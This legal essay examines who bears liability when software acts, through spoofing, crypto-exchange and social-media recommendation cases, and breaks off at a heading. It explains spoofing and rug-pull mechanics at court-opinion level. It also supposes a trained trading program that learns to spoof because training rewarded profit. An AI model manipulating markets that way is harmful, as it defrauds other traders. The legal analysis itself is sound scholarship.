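In four disputes over automated trading that courts decided between 2017 and 2026, judges focused on people who had made choices before the program ran, and asked what those people had intended or known. They did so even though a program can place an order and cancel it within a few thousandths of a second, so no person approves the individual trade. Such a program seems to have far more autonomy than Autopilot had, since George McGee was sitting in the Tesla when it hit the Tahoe.

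The four cases are mainly about attribution, that is, whose intention, knowledge or fraud it was when a computer carried out the act. None was an ordinary negligence case, so superseding causes play little part in them.

### How spoofing works

Spoofing is trying to move a price by placing an order that one means to cancel. Congress made it a crime in 2010. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, explains spoofing with corn futures, contracts to buy or sell corn at a fixed price on a later date.

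Suppose corn trades at $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to buy 25,000 bushels at $3.00. He enters a small order to buy at that price and very large orders to sell at $3.04, then $3.03, and so on downwards. Other traders' programs react to what looks like a rush of sellers, the price drops, and someone sells him the corn at $3.00. He cancels the large orders within milliseconds, because if other traders accepted them he would have to sell a huge amount of corn at a poor price. To sell the corn he bought, he reverses the scheme, entering large orders to buy at $3.00, $3.01 and $3.02 until somebody pays him $3.10. He has made ten cents a bushel, or $2,500.

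The statute forbids placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Cancelling is not a crime in itself, and Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The intent requirement is hard to apply when software places the orders, because the trader may not be watching when it does.

### Reading Coscia's intent from his program

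Michael Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper trading, he had an order to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's notation), above the market price. His program entered large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold at 32755. It then entered an order to buy five contracts at 32750, along with orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, the buy order went through, and the program cancelled the sell orders.

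All of this took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning Coscia $1.4 million, or roughly $3 per large order.

The jury had to decide whether Coscia had meant to cancel orders that he had probably never looked at individually. The prosecutors relied heavily on how the software worked. Its designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a "decoy" and "pump" the market. Park had programmed the large orders to cancel automatically if a set time passed (usually some milliseconds), if another trader filled part of a large order, or if the small orders went through. The Seventh Circuit concluded that these rules together "clearly indicate an intent to cancel".

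Coscia had no such rules for his small orders. When lawyers for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets, asked him why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." This resembles the mere-tool defence, except that the user is blaming the tool. It was unlikely to work for Coscia, because he had commissioned the program. At trial he gave a better explanation, that the rules obviously reduced his risk.

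Coscia's trading records matched the design of his trading programs. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of his small orders and 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of large orders from other high-frequency traders.

Coscia's best argument was that his large orders were real, since anyone quick enough could trade against them and people did so thousands of times. The judges rejected this argument because they thought the deception lay in the appearance of a moving market, not in any single order. They also distinguished his orders from two lawful kinds of conditional order. A fill-or-kill order is canceled unless it can be filled completely and immediately, and a stop-loss order sells once the price reaches a certain level. A trader who uses either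 one wants the trade to happen if the condition is met, but the judges found that Coscia did not want his large trades to happen at all.

The court added that no single piece of this evidence would necessarily prove spoofing. That seems right, since a rule that cancels an order after a few milliseconds is fairly common in honest trading. The rules were incriminating because Coscia had asked for them, Park could tell the jury what Coscia had asked for, and the records showed that the rules had worked. The jury convicted Coscia on all counts, the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed in August 2017.

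### Prosecuting the developer: Thakkar

Park wrote Coscia's program and testified at the trial. Six months after the appeal, prosecutors charged a developer, Jitesh Thakkar. His software firm, Edge Financial Technologies, had built a custom program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader known for his part in the 2010 "flash crash". The program could keep Sarao's large orders at the back of the queue at their price, where they were least likely to be filled.

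Sarao was the user and Thakkar the developer. Nobody claimed that Thakkar had placed the orders himself, but federal law punishes a person who knowingly helps with a crime as if he had committed it. This kind of attribution depends on what the helper knew.

The Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, and FinanceFeeds' *Jury fails to reach unanimous verdict in spoofing case targeting software developer* gives the dates of the spoofing. The counts ended as follows:

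| Count | Charge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to commit spoofing | The judge acquitted Thakkar during the trial |
| 2 | Spoofing on or about 25 February 2013, by aiding and abetting Sarao | The jury could not agree, and prosecutors dropped the charge |
| 3 | Spoofing on or about 8 March 2013, by aiding and abetting Sarao | The jury could not agree, and prosecutors dropped the charge |

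A conspiracy requires an agreement, and selling a customer a program that he uses for crime is not the same as agreeing with him to commit it. In the first week of the trial, in April 2019, Judge Robert Gettleman held that the prosecutors had not produced enough evidence of an agreement between Thakkar and Sarao, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019).

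For the other two counts, the prosecutors had to show that Thakkar knew, or had reason to know, that Sarao was using the program to spoof, and that he substantially assisted him. Sarao, who had agreed to cooperate with the authorities, testified against Thakkar. The defence argued that the program had legitimate uses. For example, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing programmer mistrial sparks questions about future DOJ prosecutions*, a trader could use it to place "fill and kill" orders on exchanges that did not offer them. The judge had also refused to instruct the jury on wilful blindness, which would have let jurors convict if they found it highly probable that Thakkar knew about the spoofing. Without that instruction or the conspiracy count, the prosecution's case was much weaker.

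The jurors deliberated for more than a day and could not agree. Ten of the twelve reportedly favoured acquittal, according to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial*. Two weeks later the government decided not to retry Thakkar, the firm reported in *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

The CFTC's civil case against Thakkar and his firm continued after the criminal case ended. In September 2019 Judge Andrea Wood denied their request for summary judgment as premature, according to FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment* (2019). The criminal result did not settle the civil claim, because a regulator does not have to prove a civil case beyond reasonable doubt.

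The hung jury set no precedent for developers, but comparing the case with Coscia is still useful. A rule that cancels orders is good evidence against a trader who asks for it and then uses it thousands of times a day, but much weaker evidence against a developer who writes it for somebody else, because the same rule can serve an honest customer. To convict a developer, prosecutors need more evidence, such as a message from the customer explaining what the rule is for, and they must persuade the jury that the developer understood it.

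### Quoine: trades at 250 times the market rate

The next dispute involved no crime. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also did about 98 per cent of the market-making on the exchange, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. Over the next six days, the number of remaining orders fell.

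The shortage set off two other programs. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it, and it automatically bought Ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had realised that one day there might be too few orders to work from, so he had given the software a fallback "deep price" of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

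B2C2 sold about 309 Ether in 13 trades and received about 3,092 Bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms said that filled orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on that claim by four judges to one.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The two customers would never have agreed to pay 250 times the market price. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades at the time, because the software made them overnight and Boonen found out in the morning. If only people's knowledge at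 the moment of the trade counted, a firm that traded by computer could never lose a case about mistake.

Quoine proposed that the judges imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor and ask what they would have understood. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, thought this artificial, since the parties had chosen to trade without meeting. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority on appeal, agreed and looked instead at what the programmer knew.

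The argument for looking to the programmer's knowledge depends on the kind of program it was. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, and it could not develop responses of its own. Thorley compared such programs to a kitchen blender, and SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, used the comparison in the title of its commentary on the case, *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* With a blender, the relevant knowledge is that of the cook, who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. Thorley reasoned that the person who switches on trading software or a robot may know very little, so the relevant person is the one who made it work as it does. A court that traces an output back through the program will eventually reach something the programmer put there.

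The majority asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the deep price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Thorley had looked at the time when Boonen wrote the relevant code, but Menon extended the period to the moment of the contract, because a programmer might learn of a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it.

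The evidence favoured Boonen on both points. He had started with a far higher deep price and had legitimate reasons for reducing it, first to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something strange happened, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. Thorley called this opportunistic but not sinister. Nothing suggested that Boonen knew about Quoine's faulty program before the trades. The majority also doubted that the customers had made the right kind of mistake, since they were wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

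### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. It required Boonen either to foresee that night's events or to believe that any trade at the deep price, whenever it happened, could only be an error. Mance asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades and the state of the market. He had evidence of the answer, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

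Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, because B2C2 saw the error at once and reversing it would have harmed no one else. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every absurd result. He held this view despite Quoine's carelessness, pointing out that a mouse might have eaten through the cable to the market-making program, and courts would have to resolve that case too.

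The majority had the better argument about the bargain. Both sides had agreed to let software trade without a final check, Quoine had written the term making trades irreversible, and its own mistake caused the trouble. But Mance's test has an advantage that mattered little in this case and could matter a lot in others. It works even when no programmer chose the result, because it judges the trade by its circumstances, however the software arrived at the price.

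Thorley had recognised that his approach might not last. He expected the law on computers and knowledge to develop, particularly where a computer created artificial intelligence and "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". He also quoted a 2018 remark by Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court that courts already know how to identify the governing mind of a company and would no doubt be able to do the same for robots.

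### Uniswap and the getaway car

Uniswap is a cryptocurrency exchange made of "smart contracts", programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that carry out trades without anyone's approval. Hayden Adams invented it, and his company, Uniswap Labs, launched it in 2018. Anyone can create a new token and sell it there without giving a name or passing a check.

Traders on Uniswap buy from a pool of two tokens instead of from one another. The program sets the price by a formula, *x* × *y* = *k*, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool and a trade must leave *k* the same. In a fraud that traders call a rug pull, a swindler might open a pool with 10 Ether and 1,000,000 tokens that he has just invented, so *k* is 10 million. A buyer puts in 10 Ether, which makes 20, so the pool may keep only 500,000 tokens and the buyer receives the other 500,000 (less a fee of 0.3 per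 cent, which goes to whoever supplied the pool). The swindler then withdraws everything in the pool, including the buyer's 10 Ether, and the buyer is left with tokens that nobody will buy.

Nessa Risley and other investors lost money on dozens of tokens that they described as scams. The sellers were anonymous, which left the investors with "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant", as the Southern District of New York put it in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc. et al* (2023). So they sued Uniswap Labs, Adams, a related foundation and several investment firms under federal securities law. They argued that Labs controlled the exchange, because its contracts held the tokens and its software routed every trade, and that it knew about the scams and did nothing to stop them.

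According to Fortune (2023), the investors' lawyers compared Uniswap to a company whose driverless cars were crashing all over the roads. Uniswap's lawyers said that suing it was like suing the manufacturer of a self-driving car because somebody had used the car to break a traffic rule or rob a bank. Judge Katherine Polk Failla saw merit in Uniswap's comparison. The Block's *Uniswap founder Hayden Adams hails 'based' scam tokens ruling* quotes her as writing that "it defies logic" to hold the drafter of a platform's code liable for someone else's misuse of the platform. She dismissed the claims in August 2023 and suggested that the investors take their concerns to Congress.

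The federal appeals court in New York agreed with Failla about the securities claims in February 2025 but told her to consider the state-law claims, the National Law Review reported. The investors then alleged aiding and abetting fraud, unfair practices against consumers and unjust enrichment, and in March 2026 Failla permanently dismissed those claims too. The investors had not plausibly alleged that Uniswap actually knew of the frauds or substantially assisted them, according to Invezz's *Uniswap wins final dismissal in multi year class action alleging fraud* (2026). General awareness that some users commit crimes does not amount to joining in a particular crime. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) connects her reasoning with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the group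 behind it used their services.

Failla threw out the investors' claims on motions to dismiss, so the claims failed even on the investors' own version of the facts. That is a stronger result for developers than Thakkar's hung jury. But her rulings do not settle whether the maker of an exchange can be liable for designing it carelessly, because nobody asked her to decide a negligence claim about the lack of checks on new tokens. Such a claim would be hard to win, since the investors lost only money.

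The car comparison also covers two different wrongs. A robber who rides to the bank in a self-driving car commits the robbery himself, and the car drives as it should. If the car runs a red light on the way, the fault is in its driving, and the manufacturer may be responsible. Uniswap resembled the ride to the bank. Its code priced and executed each trade correctly, the swindler chose to empty the pool, and honest sellers used the same functions every day. For the investors' comparison to hold, the exchange itself would have needed a defect, such as a pricing error that cost buyers money with no swindler involved.

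### When the program works out its own strategy

In all four disputes, the program carried out choices that a person had made earlier. The courts differed over whose choices mattered because different people had made them.

| Case | The earlier choice | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | To cancel large orders before anyone could fill them | The trader who commissioned the program | Guilty |
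| Thakkar | To use a custom program for spoofing | The customer | No conviction of the developer |
| Quoine | To fall back on a price of 10 Bitcoin | The director who wrote the program | The trades were binding |
| Uniswap | To sell worthless tokens and empty the pool | Unknown sellers | The exchange's makers were not liable |

This reasoning is sound for programs that follow rules somebody wrote, but it is not clear that it works for a program that learns its strategy. It has also spread to newer systems. In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI agent has been described as a tool under a hacking statute.

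Suppose Coscia had hired a developer to train a trading program instead of writing one. The developer lets it trade in a simulated market millions of times and rewards it for profit. Eventually it begins to place large orders and cancel them, because that sequence made money in training. No one wrote a cancelling rule or mentioned a decoy. In the real market, its record might look exactly like Coscia's, with 0.08 per cent of the large orders filled. The record would prove what the program does, but not that any person intended to cancel the orders, which the statute requires.

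The prosecutors would have to look at how the developer trained the program. If he had deducted points every time another trader filled a large order, he would have come close to writing Park's cancelling rules, and a jury could draw the same conclusion from the deductions as from those rules. If he had rewarded only profit, he would have chosen only to make money, as every trader does.

Menon's longer period helps here. An operator who reads the first week's records, sees thousands of cancelled large orders and leaves the program running has a fairly good idea of what it will do next. A court could find his intent in the decision to keep using a spoofing program, without pretending that the developer planned anything. This reasoning does not cover an operator who never reads the records. To convict him, prosecutors would need something like the wilful blindness instruction that the judge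 refused in Thakkar's trial, and they would have to show that he avoided the truth on purpose. An operator who was simply lazy would probably escape conviction.

Civil courts would have a similar problem with the programmer's knowledge. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind decides whether one side of a contract knew of the other's mistake when an AI system made the deal with no person involved. Despite the paper's title, the problem can also arise with deterministic systems. A trained neural network can give the same answer to the same input every time, even though nobody chose the answers. And a program that picks the size of each order at random between five and ten contracts is not deterministic, yet its programmer decided everything about it that matters. The important part of the Singapore court's description was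 that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses. When a program can, a court may trace an output back to the training and still not find anyone who chose it.

Mance's test would be less affected by this, because a judge can ask what a reasonable trader would have made of a price 250 times too high without knowing how the software produced it. The test is a good way to decide whether someone should give the money back, but it is much less useful for deciding whom to punish, because even a very obvious wrong does not show that any particular person intended it.

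Negligence avoids part of the problem, since it does not require intent. A person who lost money to the trained program could argue that a careful developer would have tested it for spoofing before letting it trade. Spoofing is a well-known way to make money in futures markets, so a developer who rewarded the program only for profit would struggle to argue that its spoofing was unforeseeable. The loss would again be purely financial, but the claim would rest on the developer's own earlier fault, so nobody would need to decide whether the program had a mind.

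The Uniswap case would also be different if the exchange had learned from experience which tokens to show each visitor to bring in the most fees, and so showed worthless tokens to the people most likely to buy them. The swindlers would still be committing the fraud, but the exchange's software would have selected their victims. Its makers could no longer say that it had only carried out a trade that two other people wanted.

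## Recommendation algorithms and another person's crime: Patterson v. Meta

Social media companies already run software much like that imaginary exchange. A recommendation algorithm uses what a person has watched and clicked to predict which post will keep them on the site, then shows them that post. No employee picks the post, and the user did not ask for it. In *Patterson v. Meta*, survivors and relatives of people murdered in a Buffalo supermarket argued that such software had helped lead a teenager to commit the killings. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected their claims on 23 November 2026 by four votes to three. The majority held that the crime was too extraordinary for the main defendants to be a legal cause of it, even if they had designed their sites badly.

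### What the families alleged

On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, who was 18 and white, shot 13 people at the Tops Friendly Market, killing ten, all of them Black. He broadcast the attack on Twitch, Amazon's live-video service. Gendron believed the "Great Replacement" theory, which holds that elites are deliberately replacing white people with immigrants and minorities. In 2023 he admitted in court that he had believed what he read on the internet and had "acted out of hate", as Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. He is serving a life sentence on state charges and could receive the death penalty in a separate federal trial.

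The families and survivors brought four lawsuits. The original defendants included Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Alphabet (Google and YouTube), Snap, Reddit, Discord, Amazon and the message board 4chan. In one suit, filed in May 2023, the plaintiffs blamed the "defective and unreasonably dangerous design" of the defendants' products, according to Manatt's *Communications Decency Act Does Not Bar Claims Against Social Media Companies*.

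The plaintiffs alleged that the companies built their sites to encourage compulsive use and promote extreme content, and that Gendron became addicted and his mental health declined. They said the sites kept showing him racist and violent material until he believed it, and that he then planned and carried out the killings. His diary gave some evidence for the early steps of this account, describing him as an online "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded".

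The mere-tool defence does not fit these facts well. Gendron used the feeds as intended, by scrolling through them, and they did not carry out a choice of his in the way that Coscia's program carried out Coscia's. The families complained that the feeds had influenced him. But the companies could still argue that the decision to murder people was entirely Gendron's, and that argument won. The families did not claim that the shooting was the companies' own act, so the dispute was entirely about whether the companies were at fault before it.

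The plaintiffs targeted the design of the sites rather than the racist posts because Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. How far the statute protects recommendations is a separate dispute that other courts have addressed more directly.

### Three courts and three answers

Justice Paula Feroleto, the trial judge in Erie County, refused to dismiss the claims in March 2024. The companies appealed, and New York's Appellate Division, an intermediate court, reversed her order 3–2 in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The majority thought Section 230 and the First Amendment's free speech protection both covered the companies. "Under no circumstances are they protected by neither," Insurance Journal quoted them as writing. The two dissenters answered that neither protection applied because the families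 were not trying to hold anyone liable for third-party content.

The families appealed again. The New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed the case for 15 September, and the first question it listed was whether the lower court had been wrong to hold that social media platforms are not products. A ruling on that question would have been important for AI developers, who also argue about whether software is a product, but the judges decided the case without one.

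The majority dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230, because the plaintiffs alleged that those services were addictive without identifying the addictive features. The dissenters agreed about Discord, Twitch and 4chan but disagreed about Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, where the majority relied on causation alone.

The majority wrote that, even if the allegations were true, the complaints did not show that the shooting was "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed and run their platforms. In its view, Gendron's acts were extraordinary enough to break the chain of causation "as a matter of law", meaning that no reasonable jury could have found otherwise. The families therefore lost before they could question the companies' engineers or read internal documents.

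The opinion is unsigned and has six paragraphs and only a few citations (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). Goldman suspects that the much longer dissent started out as the majority opinion and that Judge Caitlin Halligan then changed sides. He is guessing, but the majority did need her vote. A footnote limits the ruling to "the unusual facts of this case", in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. A teenager suing over their own addiction could therefore still win in New York.

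### Judge Halligan and the dissent

Halligan agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products". Four of the seven judges therefore accepted the first half of the families' case. She parted from the dissenters over the second half and gave four reasons:

- Gendron's crime was "painstakingly planned and extraordinarily violent".
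- She knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused someone to commit a violent crime.
- If a correlation between social media use and a type of crime were enough, companies could be liable for almost anything their users did.
- The families' theory depended on the content itself, which they acknowledged was a necessary link in the chain.

Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the dissenters, thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice that their products, and their failure to warn about them, could set off such violence. "No federal or state law requires that we slam the courthouse door", she wrote, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

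### New York's rule on foreseeable crimes

Both sides could find support in earlier New York cases. In the leading case, *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a contractor digging up a street in Mount Vernon had put a single wooden barricade in front of the trench. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed through it. His car hit a worker and splashed him with enamel heated to 400 degrees. The Court of Appeals upheld the contractor's liability. The contractor could not have predicted the seizure or the enamel, but the flimsy barricade was careless because a car might enter the site. This is New York's version of the rule in section 449 of the Restatement, under which a later act does not excuse a defendant if it is "the very same risk which renders the actor negligent". The court added that juries should generally decide what was foreseeable.

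*Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983) extended this to crimes. Two 15-year-olds working at a Buffalo high school stole chemicals from an unlocked storeroom and dropped them out of a window, meaning to collect them later. An eight-year-old found them first and was badly burned. An intentional or criminal act generally breaks the chain of causation, but the judges held that this rule did not apply because the theft was "itself the foreseeable harm that shapes the duty imposed"; that is, schools lock up chemicals to stop children from taking them.

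Judges have also ended cases without a jury. In *Santiago v. New York City Housing Authority* (1984), a jammed outer door kept a woman from getting back into her building, and an unknown person shot her in the leg. The New York Court of Appeals called the shooting "extraordinary and unforeseeable as a matter of law". An appeals court reasoned similarly in *Tennant v. Lascelle* (2018), where the defendant had allegedly failed to supervise a child who was murdered by another person that night. The judges assumed the defendant was careless but still held that the murder broke the chain of causation.

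*Scurry v. New York City Housing Authority* (2023) is much better for the Buffalo families. It combined the cases of two women whose killers entered public housing through doors with broken locks. The landlord argued that the locks did not matter because a killer targeting a particular victim would have got in anyway. The Court of Appeals refused to clear the landlord on that basis without a trial, because locks are meant to keep out people who intend to hurt residents.

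*Scurry* makes Halligan's first reason look weak. If a planned, targeted murder can be a foreseeable result of a broken lock, planning does not by itself make a crime unforeseeable. Neither does extreme violence, for the reason the California judges gave in 1970. Meta, at least, would find it hard to call a livestreamed racist massacre unimaginable in 2022, because in March 2019 a believer in the same theory had murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook.

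The planning is more relevant to independence. The broken lock in *Scurry* was still broken when the killer came through the door, whereas Gendron researched and prepared his attack at length and could have stopped on any day. The families would reply that the platforms had damaged his judgment, so the planning was a symptom of that damage and not an independent decision. A jury might not have believed this, but judges seldom settle claims about a person's state of mind from the complaint alone.

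### How many killers a careful company should expect

Halligan's worry about correlation is her best argument, but it combines two problems, which an invented example can separate. Suppose a site has two billion users, and one design choice raises each user's chance of committing a massacre in a given year by one in a billion. Nobody at the company could say which users will do it, and any particular user almost certainly won't. But because the choice affects all two billion users, the company should expect two extra massacres a year. The risk can therefore be foreseeable to whoever makes the design choice, even though it is tiny for each user.

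Now suppose that users of the site commit ten massacres a year, eight of which would have happened under any design. The chance that the design made the difference in any one attack is 20 per cent, but a civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not did so. The victims' families would therefore lose on factual cause unless they had evidence about the particular killer. The Buffalo families had some, since Gendron's diary and his statement in court both concerned how the internet had affected him.

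If this is the real difficulty, it was a poor reason to end the case at the start, because documents and expert witnesses could have helped to show whether the sites' design changed Gendron or merely entertained him. The counterargument is that companies would have to pay for years of litigation after every crime by a heavy user, including the large majority that their products had nothing to do with. Halligan's point that the potential liability "would sweep broadly, to say the least" seems to be as much about this cost as about causation.

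The families also had trouble describing the danger, because the theory that best avoided Section 230 had the weakest causal argument. Under both *Derdiarian* and *Kush*, a court considers what risk made the defendant's conduct careless. If the fault was building an addictive site, the obvious risks are lost sleep, depression and self-harm, which are far from the murder of strangers. A racist massacre fits much better if the fault was promoting extremist material to a young man who was becoming an extremist. But that theory makes the content essential, which raises the Section 230 problem again.

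A different claim over the same shooting is a better fit. Insurance Journal also reported a suit against MEAN LLC, a Georgia gun-accessory maker whose lock was meant to fix a magazine in place on a rifle. Gendron had removed the lock from his. If the lock was too easy to remove, the risk that a buyer would remove it is what made it defective, much as the risk of theft is what makes it careless to leave a storeroom open.

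The majority's footnote suggests it mattered that the platforms harmed the plaintiffs only through the shooter. That cannot be a general bar to recovery. Autopilot harmed Naibel Benavides only by affecting George McGee's attention, and the Florida jury still held Tesla responsible for a third of the loss. However, McGee never intended to hit anyone, and New York judges have usually been more willing to end a case when the person who directly caused the harm meant to kill.

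### Twitter v. Taamneh and knowing assistance

Three years before the Buffalo ruling, the US Supreme Court also sided with social media companies after a massacre, for a different reason. On 1 January 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov, acting for the Islamic State, murdered 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US federal law that lets American victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

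The family alleged that the Islamic State had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that the recommendation algorithms had shown its posts to the users most likely to be interested, and that the companies knew about it and did too little. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that this was not aiding and abetting. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a helper must take a conscious and culpable part in the wrong. The companies had opened their sites to everyone, and their relationship with the Islamic State was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent".

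The family argued that recommending posts went beyond passively hosting them. Thomas replied that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" because they matched any post, including the terrorists' videos, with any user likely to watch it. In his view, once the algorithms were running, the family's real complaint was that the companies had failed to remove the Islamic State. He saw no duty requiring them to cut off customers who used an ordinary service for crime, just as a telephone company has no such duty. He left room for a different result if a platform deliberately chose to promote one terrorist group's content.

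The court did not rule that Masharipov's crime superseded anything the platforms had done. In a claim for aiding and abetting, the plaintiff has to prove the crime, and the question is whether the defendant joined in it.

| | Aiding a crime, as in *Taamneh* | Defective design, as in *Patterson* |
|---|---|---|
| What the killer's crime does to the claim | It is necessary, since there must be a crime to aid | It can defeat the claim, if nobody could have foreseen it |
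| What the company must have known | That it was helping wrongdoers | Nothing about the particular wrongdoer, if a careful company would have foreseen that kind of harm |
| What the company must have done | Taken a conscious part and helped substantially | Sold or run something with a dangerous design |
| Whose wrong the company answers for | The killer's | Its own |

The last row shows why the justices demanded so much. Someone who aids a terrorist attack is liable for the attack itself. This is a form of attribution, as in the prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar, which also depended on what the software's supplier had known. A loose test would make banks, phone companies and internet providers accomplices to most of their customers' crimes. A design claim makes a company liable only for its own carelessness, so courts can require less knowledge.

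*Taamneh* therefore gave Meta little direct help against the Buffalo families, who did not have to prove that anyone at the company knew of Gendron or wanted him to succeed. The facts also differed, since Alassaf's family did not allege that Masharipov had ever used the platforms, while Gendron's heavy use of them was the core of the Buffalo complaints.

Thomas's description of the algorithms is also less useful to a defendant in a design case. If an algorithm treats a cooking video and a murderer's manifesto alike, that is good evidence that its owner was not helping the murderer, but it is no defence to a claim that a careful company would have built one that distinguished between them.

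## Recommendation as the platform's own conduct: Anderson v. TikTok and K.G.M. v. Meta

A plaintiff has to overcome Section 230 before she can argue that a careful company would have built a better feed. Congress passed the law in 1996, when courts had begun to hold online services liable for the offensive posts they missed if they had removed others. This liability gave services a reason not to remove any posts.

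Judges in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, apply the statute as a three-part test: the defendant must run an online service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must have come from somebody else. TikTok and Meta plainly run online services, so plaintiffs attack the other two parts. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother argued that the harmful information was the platform's own. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman argued that the companies had broken a duty to design a safe service, which is unrelated to publishing. Both arguments concern what the company did, not what its users posted. The mother's argument is a form of attribution, and the young woman's is an earlier-fault argument.

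### A video that a ten-year-old did not ask for

When someone opens TikTok, its "For You Page" plays videos that an algorithm picks using the person's demographics, past behaviour online and other signals. In December 2021 the page showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a "Blackout Challenge" video, one of many that encouraged viewers to choke themselves on camera. She died after trying the challenge.

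Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, for negligence and strict product liability. TikTok had not made the video, so she alleged that the algorithm was defective because it had recommended the challenge to children. A federal trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived much of it in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc*. Its argument has four steps:

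1. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that compiling and ordering other people's speech is itself expressive, even when an algorithm does the ordering.
2. TikTok's algorithm, as the complaint described it, decided which videos to include on Nylah's page and how to present them. The recommendation was therefore TikTok's own "expressive activity".
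3. If the recommendation is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's own speech under Section 230.
4. Section 230 protects a company only from claims over information "provided by another". The mother was suing over the recommendation, which TikTok had provided itself.

The judges limited their ruling to videos the child had not searched for. They relied on TikTok having promoted the video without any specific request from Nylah. If she had found it by searching, they said, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's videos. MLRC's *Third Circuit Cites First Amendment to Limit § 230 Protection* (2024) describes the ruling as covering "sua sponte" recommendations, those a platform makes on its own initiative.

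The Third Circuit attributed the recommendation to TikTok, but not the video or the child's act. Nylah's mother still had to prove that the feed was defective or that TikTok had been careless, and that this caused the death. She has a better argument on causation than the Buffalo families had in *Patterson v. Meta*. If pushing dangerous dares at children is careless, it is because children copy them, so Nylah's imitation is the hazard that makes the conduct careless. TikTok can still argue that the First Amendment protects its recommendations, and the ruling arguably helps that argument by calling them speech.

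### Objections to the argument from Moody

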